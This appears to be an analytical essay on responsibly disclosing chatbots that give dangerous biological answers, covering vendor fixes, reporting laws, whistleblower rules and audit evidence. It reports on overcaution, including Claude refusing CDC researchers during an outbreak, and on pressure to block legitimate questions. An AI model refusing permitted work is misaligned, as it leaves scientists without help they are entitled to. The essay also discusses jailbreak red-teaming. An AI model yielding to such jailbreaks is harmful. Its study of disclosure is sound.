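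### A biological weakness that companies repaired before publication

Another group of companies has already privately disclosed, fixed and then published a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins could alter a toxin's sequence enough for this software to miss it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea on computers with help from two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes what followed.

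The researchers first had to decide whom they could tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, reasoned that people who could quickly repeat the experiment were already close enough to the problem to be included. Microsoft's security staff suggested following the CERT approach to unknown software flaws. The group brought in other specialists in confidence, and they developed and installed patches. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the aim as working "quickly and quietly" with the people who could update the software.

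The team published the weakness in *Science* in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. About two years had passed since Horvitz first raised the problem, far longer than the usual 90 days. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work. That average does not show how the weakest tool did, and nobody had made the altered proteins to see whether they were dangerous.

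The accounts also differ on how badly the software had performed before the repair. Microsoft wrote in its article that the altered sequences passed through existing filters undetected, which could suggest that every tool had failed. Wittmann and colleagues reported more cautiously that not all of the tools could detect such sequences reliably. Both statements could be true if Microsoft was describing only the first test. Someone who read only Microsoft's article might still blame a tool that had worked fairly well.

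In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four patched tools on shorter pieces of DNA and reported each result under a label such as "Provider 1, Tool A". Two did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, although newer versions of both improved. The paper lists the authors' employers, which include screening companies and DNA suppliers, but does not match them to the labelled results.

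The labels probably made it easier for competing companies to take part. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that differences between the tools create a risk for DNA suppliers choosing software, and because of the labels, a supplier who reads the paper cannot tell which tool to avoid.

They also withheld the detailed data because it could be hazardous. Researchers can request it through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, since one of the authors works there, but legitimate researchers don't need a company's permission to check that company's results. A similar organisation could hold dangerous chatbot transcripts and let qualified biologists examine them.

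Chatbot developers could copy much of this process, but the virologist would find it harder to start. She may have only a web form, whereas Horvitz could call on Microsoft's security staff and the heads of DNA companies. The screening companies also worked together on the repair and could update their own software. No one can update every copy of an open-weight chatbot, so keeping a hazard in one private for a time would do less to protect the public.

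### What developers must report to governments

Laws on AI incidents mostly require reports after something has gone wrong in the world, so a dangerous answer to a tester may not qualify. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not obviously cover a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a virologist who harms nobody.

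New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a test result alone would not meet that definition either.

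The virologist can still contact an authority voluntarily. SB 53 requires California to give developers and members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and it exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. She could name the models to the state without making the names public, though the office receiving her report might decide that her finding was not a critical safety incident. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require, so she would have to prepare this one without it.

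### Whether a hired scientist can name the model

Suppose one of the developers had hired the virologist under a contract that prohibited her from discussing the results. Laws differ on whether she could safely give a government the model's name.

SB 53 would not protect her because she is an outside consultant, not an employee. The law prevents developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even for them, it protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to newspapers.

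New York's general whistleblower law, which is separate from the RAISE Act, is more useful to a scientist hired to test a chatbot. It counts individual independent contractors as employees if they work for a business and are not employers themselves. It protects them from retaliation when they tell a public body about something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In most cases they must first try in good faith to notify the company. The scientist could plausibly qualify and name the model to a state agency, but the law does not give her a general right to publish the name.

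European law offers the broadest protection of the three. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove this protection if the scientist has reasonable grounds to think disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. She could then name the model to the AI Office. In limited circumstances she could also go public, for example if the authorities had failed to act in time or the public was in imminent danger.

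However, the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, and one dangerous answer does not prove that a developer broke the AI Act. Her case would be stronger with evidence that the company knew about a serious biological risk and had not taken the steps the Act requires. An American scientist hired by an American company would also have to show that European law applied to her.

### When the developers disagree about publication

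Once the virologist without a contract has told everyone, two of the three developers may repair their chatbots within 90 days while the third asks for another six months. Naming all three on the agreed date would draw attention to a weakness that still exists, but if she names only the two that have finished, she embarrasses them and protects the company that has yet to fix its chatbot.

She could avoid some of this by telling all three companies at the start that she will name them on the same day and say when each one fixed the problem, or that it hasn't. The slowest company would then have a reason to hurry. She could give it a short extension if it showed a coordinator such as CERT that it was making progress. She could still withhold the wording after publication.

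## What happens when a system is named or left unnamed

The virologist expects that a fixed date for naming all three developers will make the slowest one act sooner. A critic could reply that the announcement will lead attackers to whichever chatbot still has the weakness. Researchers have measured similar effects in both cases, though mostly outside biology.

### What each side assumes

Naming a system can pressure its developer to fix a weakness, provided the developer cares what customers, journalists and officials think of its product and is able to fix it. Outsiders can also repeat the test, and regulators know whom to question. The case for withholding the name depends on the assumptions that attackers don't already know which system to ask, and that developers who fear bad publicity will hire fewer testers and share less with the ones they hire.

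Kevin Esvelt, who named the chatbots he had tested, told The New York Times that companies "can't fix" a problem unless an expert warns them about it. An expert could give developers that warning privately, so the argument for naming the chatbots publicly depends on his further hope that public scrutiny will push companies to act.

Attackers probably know about the famous chatbots already. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons before the Wall Street Journal wrote about them. An attacker would learn more from the name of a little-known model that rarely refuses than from the name "ChatGPT". This is a drawback of publishing full rankings such as SecureBio's, though SecureBio's own results suggest that it is a small one.

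The fear about cooperation also has some support. METR and Redwood Research admitted that the risk of discouraging future invitations had influenced how they wrote their report on OpenAI. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026, after journalists had spent a year repeatedly naming their products in alarming stories. The companies had other reasons, including that summer's security incidents, so this shows only that bad publicity did not end cooperation.

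### Face-analysis companies in a public audit

The closest comparison with measured results is an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 the Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the auditors published the companies' names in February 2018.

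That August, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on the same three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
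| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

The three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn most attention to, cutting their error rates by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The auditors had not given the test photographs to any company, so the named companies are unlikely to have improved by training on them.

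The study's main weakness, also visible in the table, is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police forces used its product, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit, which means Kairos knew about the problem even though it was not one of the companies accused of it.

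The order of events complicates the result further. The auditors sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before publication, with the companies' names removed. IBM improved its system in time for the lead author to present the new version's results when the study came out. It must have done much of the work before the study publicly named it, perhaps because it expected the publicity. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months and released their new versions a day apart. This fits Raji and Buolamwini's view that companies named together feel pressure to keep up with one another, though it may be a coincidence.

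The audit therefore supports warning companies privately and then naming several at once, which is close to the virologist's plan. It cannot show how much of the improvement the companies would have made after the warning alone.

### Software companies and published flaws

Research on software has a larger sample. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a security flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. The study's earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the figure at 2.37 times and estimated that immediate disclosure brought the repair forward by almost 29 days.

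These figures make it possible to work out roughly when naming a chatbot would do more good than harm. The number of misuse attempts while a weakness is open is

attempts = attempts per day × days until repair

Suppose a weakness would stay open for 100 days on average if nobody named the chatbot, and that naming it multiplied the daily chance of a repair by 2.37, as disclosure did in software. If that chance is the same every day, the average wait falls to 100/2.37, or about 42 days. Naming then reduces the total number of attempts to exploit the weakness unless it leads to more than 2.37 times as many attempts per day.

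The calculation treats all attempts as equally dangerous, but a skilled biologist who reads the warning could pose more danger than hundreds of curious users. It also assumes that the repair works. Still, it shows what the two sides would need to measure. For a chatbot as well known as ChatGPT, a warning without a jailbreak seems unlikely to more than double the number of serious attempts.

Publishing the jailbreak as well could be much worse. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research comparing how quickly attackers exploited flaws with how quickly defenders patched them. Attackers were faster in about nine of the 15 months studied, and defenders were faster in the rest. The research found that the timing of exploit code, a working means of attack, could give either side the advantage. For a chatbot, the equivalent of exploit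 code is the wording that gets past its safeguards.

The defenders struggled partly because some organisations do not or cannot install a repair in time. A developer that runs its own chatbot has an advantage because a new filter can protect every user of the service at once.

The software research also supports sending reports through a coordinator. Companies repaired flaws faster when the CERT Coordination Center had handled them. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT's established contacts with companies and its analysis of the flaws might explain this.

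### Why biology is different

The face-analysis auditors could publish all their findings because error rates can't be used to hurt people. A published software flaw is dangerous mainly until users install the fix. But a chatbot's answer about a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, no matter how the developer changes the chatbot.

A careful biologist therefore names the product but withholds the flaw, a combination the software research did not test. The software companies had customers who could read about the flaw and attackers who could use it. Outsiders cannot fully check the biologist's warning about a chatbot, and the developer can point this out in reply. The effect of naming the product alone is probably smaller than 2.37 times.

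The people at risk are also different. A company that bought poor face-analysis software had a faulty product, and a company with unpatched software could lose its own data. But someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters loses nothing when it gives a stranger dangerous advice. Stricter safeguards may even make the chatbot worse for some paying customers, particularly biologists. Market pressure, which should have helped in both earlier cases, could therefore discourage a fix here. Naming would have to work mainly through the developer's reputation, its employees, the courts and regulators.

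Improvement is also harder to recognise than it is with faces, where making fewer mistakes is plainly better. A higher refusal rate may include more refusals of legitimate questions.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. In the calculation above, any extra attempts that result from naming such a model are therefore a pure loss. The usual argument that naming speeds up repairs does not apply, so a scientist would need another reason to name the model. For example, naming it might persuade the developer to train its next model differently, or warn the companies that screen DNA orders.

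### What developers did after biological findings

The biological cases vary in whether the public learned the developer's name, but none has a comparison group.

| Finding | What the public learned | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relman's test before release | No company or product | Added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient |
| Weakness in DNA-screening software | Results under coded labels | Installed repairs before publication |
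| Virus protocol from Deep Research | Google's name | Said that its newest models would refuse |
| Esvelt's questions about a threat to crops | Anthropic's name | Changed Claude's filters, though an older version still answered |
| NBC News's jailbreak | OpenAI's name and four models | Appeared not to have fixed several models by publication |

Developers made repairs whether or not their systems were named. The screening companies made the most thorough repairs, but they had joined the project willingly, so their example does not show that a reluctant company would do the same in private.

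In the cases where Google and Anthropic had acted, they did so before The New York Times published their names. A reporter's request for comment may work like the auditors' letter of December 2017, because the company learns from it that publicity is coming. But Anthropic might also have acted on a private warning from Esvelt or someone else.

Naming had a clearer effect on what the companies had to explain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly defended their chatbots' answers, but the unnamed developer in Relman's case never had to defend the safeguards that Relman thought inadequate.

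It is unclear whether publicity led to Gemini's later improvement. The newspaper criticised its refusal record on 29 April 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more of SecureBio's hazardous questions in July than in May. But the same article named ChatGPT and Claude, and between May and July GPT-5.5 became less strict and Claude hardly changed. If publicity led to the improvement, it did so at only one of the three companies, although only Google had been criticised for its refusal rate as well as for particular conversations.

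SecureBio also first tested Gemini 12 days after the article, so it has no measurement from before the publicity. Google may already have planned its new filter or added it after a private report. To find the cause, researchers would need to test named and unnamed models several times before and after a warning. That would also fill the gap in the face-analysis study.

### How later accounts fill the gap

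When a warning omits the developer's name, people who retell it can attach the finding to the wrong company without noticing. In its version of Relman's story, the technology news site Futurism described his test and immediately afterward quoted OpenAI and Anthropic as "downplaying" expert opinion. In the original article, both companies were replying to conversations that Esvelt had shared, and OpenAI's comment concerned only the one about substances released at high altitude. Futurism's article does not mention Esvelt, so its readers could easily conclude, without any support from the original, that both companies were answering Relman and that one of them had made his chatbot.

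Futurism also changed the reason for Relman's silence, reporting that he would not name the pathogen or the company for fear of inspiring someone to use the information. He had given that reason for withholding the pathogen, but had cited his confidentiality agreement for withholding the chatbot. The company could release him from that agreement, but Futurism's readers would have no reason to ask it to, because the article presented his silence as a safety judgement that only he could reconsider.

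*AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines the cases in another way. Its AI-written summary begins with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then describes tests by experts hired by AI companies, including advice on modifying pathogens. Each statement has some basis in the newspaper's report, since company-hired experts did share conversations with the newspaper. But a reader could infer from the two together that one of the three named chatbots gave Relman the advice on modifying a pathogen, which nobody has established. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher who counts entries by company may not see the warning.

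The entry also classifies the matter as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", partly because of an arrest in India. According to The New York Times, police in Gujarat accused a physician of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a lethal toxin. A lead investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information he sought was already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

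The entry presents this as a sign of "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". But the police accused the man only of planning an attack, and the investigator's remark does not show whether the answers helped him. The entry also names Claude, which had no reported part in the case. Its only example of a real plot involved other companies' products.

The OECD monitor's loose summary of the Wall Street Journal's ChatGPT investigation shows that naming a system does not prevent this kind of error. But when the original source names the system, a reader can use it to correct the summary. Relman's chatbot was left unnamed, so even a careful editor has no name to check a summary against.

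### Systems that escape attention

Naming can be unfair even when every statement is true, because testers can name only what they tested. In August 2018, Amazon's face-analysis product made more mistakes overall than any of the three products named in the first audit. A customer who had read only that audit might have avoided IBM and bought from Amazon.

The same could happen with chatbots. The New York Times discussed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but gave no examples from xAI's Grok. In July, Grok refused fewer of SecureBio's hazardous questions than Claude or Gemini did. Testers can reduce the unfairness by listing every system they tried, including those that refused, and naming the well-known systems they left out.

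Companies that search for misuse also risk bad publicity. The Tom's Guide headline *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* links Claude with weapons because Anthropic examined its own records and published what it found. A competitor that had never looked would have had no such headline. If journalists treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies have a reason to look less carefully, so fair reporting should include who discovered the misuse.

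Competing AI companies can also name one another. They have the staff and computing power to run good tests, but each has an interest in publishing the results that make its rivals look worst. A company could choose the subject, the jailbreak or the week in which its own model does best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". His concern may be entirely sincere, but Anthropic also benefits when customers judge chatbots by their biological safeguards, because Claude has high refusal rates.

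Comparisons of rival developers' models can be easier to trust when the developers test each other's. When Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, each knew that the other would publish too, which gave both a reason to be fair. Anthropic had no such arrangement with Moonshot when it accused the company of passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

### The pressure to refuse too much

When a report names the developer whose model gave a dangerous answer, the developer can protect its reputation most quickly by blocking more questions, including some legitimate ones from people such as scientists working against disease.

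Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude refused requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease people usually catch from rodents. The account is second-hand, apparently drawn from the Wall Street Journal, and covers a single episode. To judge how serious it was, a reader would need to know which version of Claude the researchers used, what they asked and whether the refusals delayed their work.

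The case is at least plausible, given how often the strictest models refused SecureBio's borderline questions. It also shows why a blanket block is a poor response to publicity. Someone who asks how a virus spreads may be trying to stop it, and a developer could verify an institution like the CDC. Esvelt's proposal to restrict more biology but let approved users through would have helped these researchers if the CDC had been on the approved list.

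In August 2026, a few weeks after Constantin's article, Anthropic greatly reduced the number of biology questions that Claude Fable 5 blocked. The CDC case may not have been the reason, and the change might not have helped the CDC's researchers, because the filters still blocked virology.

Some scientists worry about the loss of new medicines as well as delays in an outbreak. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used an AI model called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that the latest version of Evo can design proteins to fight cancer but could also design new toxins. A rule strict enough to block the toxins might also block some medicines.

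Testers can balance the pressure on developers by naming systems that refuse legitimate questions as well as those that give dangerous answers. SecureBio already publishes how often each model refuses legitimate questions. A newspaper could also put a few ordinary research questions to the chatbots it criticises, so that a developer that had blocked all of virology would get a bad result too.

### What officials can do with a name

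Naming a model helps a government only if someone there can act on the information. The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had reduced oversight of AI's risks, and that several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch in 2025 without being replaced. Federal budget requests for biodefence had fallen by nearly half that year. A White House official replied that the administration was committed to keeping Americans safe and that staff at the council and several agencies were working on biodefence.

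The official steps the United States took later in 2026 are weak evidence that the biological warnings had an effect. In their letter to Anthropic, members of Congress asked about security incidents, and the White House accord covered AI evaluation more generally. Governments may also have acted privately, particularly after Anthropic shared its findings on one of its five cases with the authorities.

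When only the company is named, officials can do more with that information than the public can. The Wall Street Journal's investigation did not make clear which version of ChatGPT had given the dangerous answers, but it identified OpenAI as the company that had stored the conversations. An investigator with the legal power to demand those records could use them to identify the version. OpenAI had banned the users without telling the authorities, so many officials may have first learned from the newspaper that there were records to request.

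Relman's warning gives investigators much less information. To examine the chatbot he warned about, officials would have to question every likely developer or persuade him to name it. They could approach him easily, though, because he has advised the federal government on biological threats.
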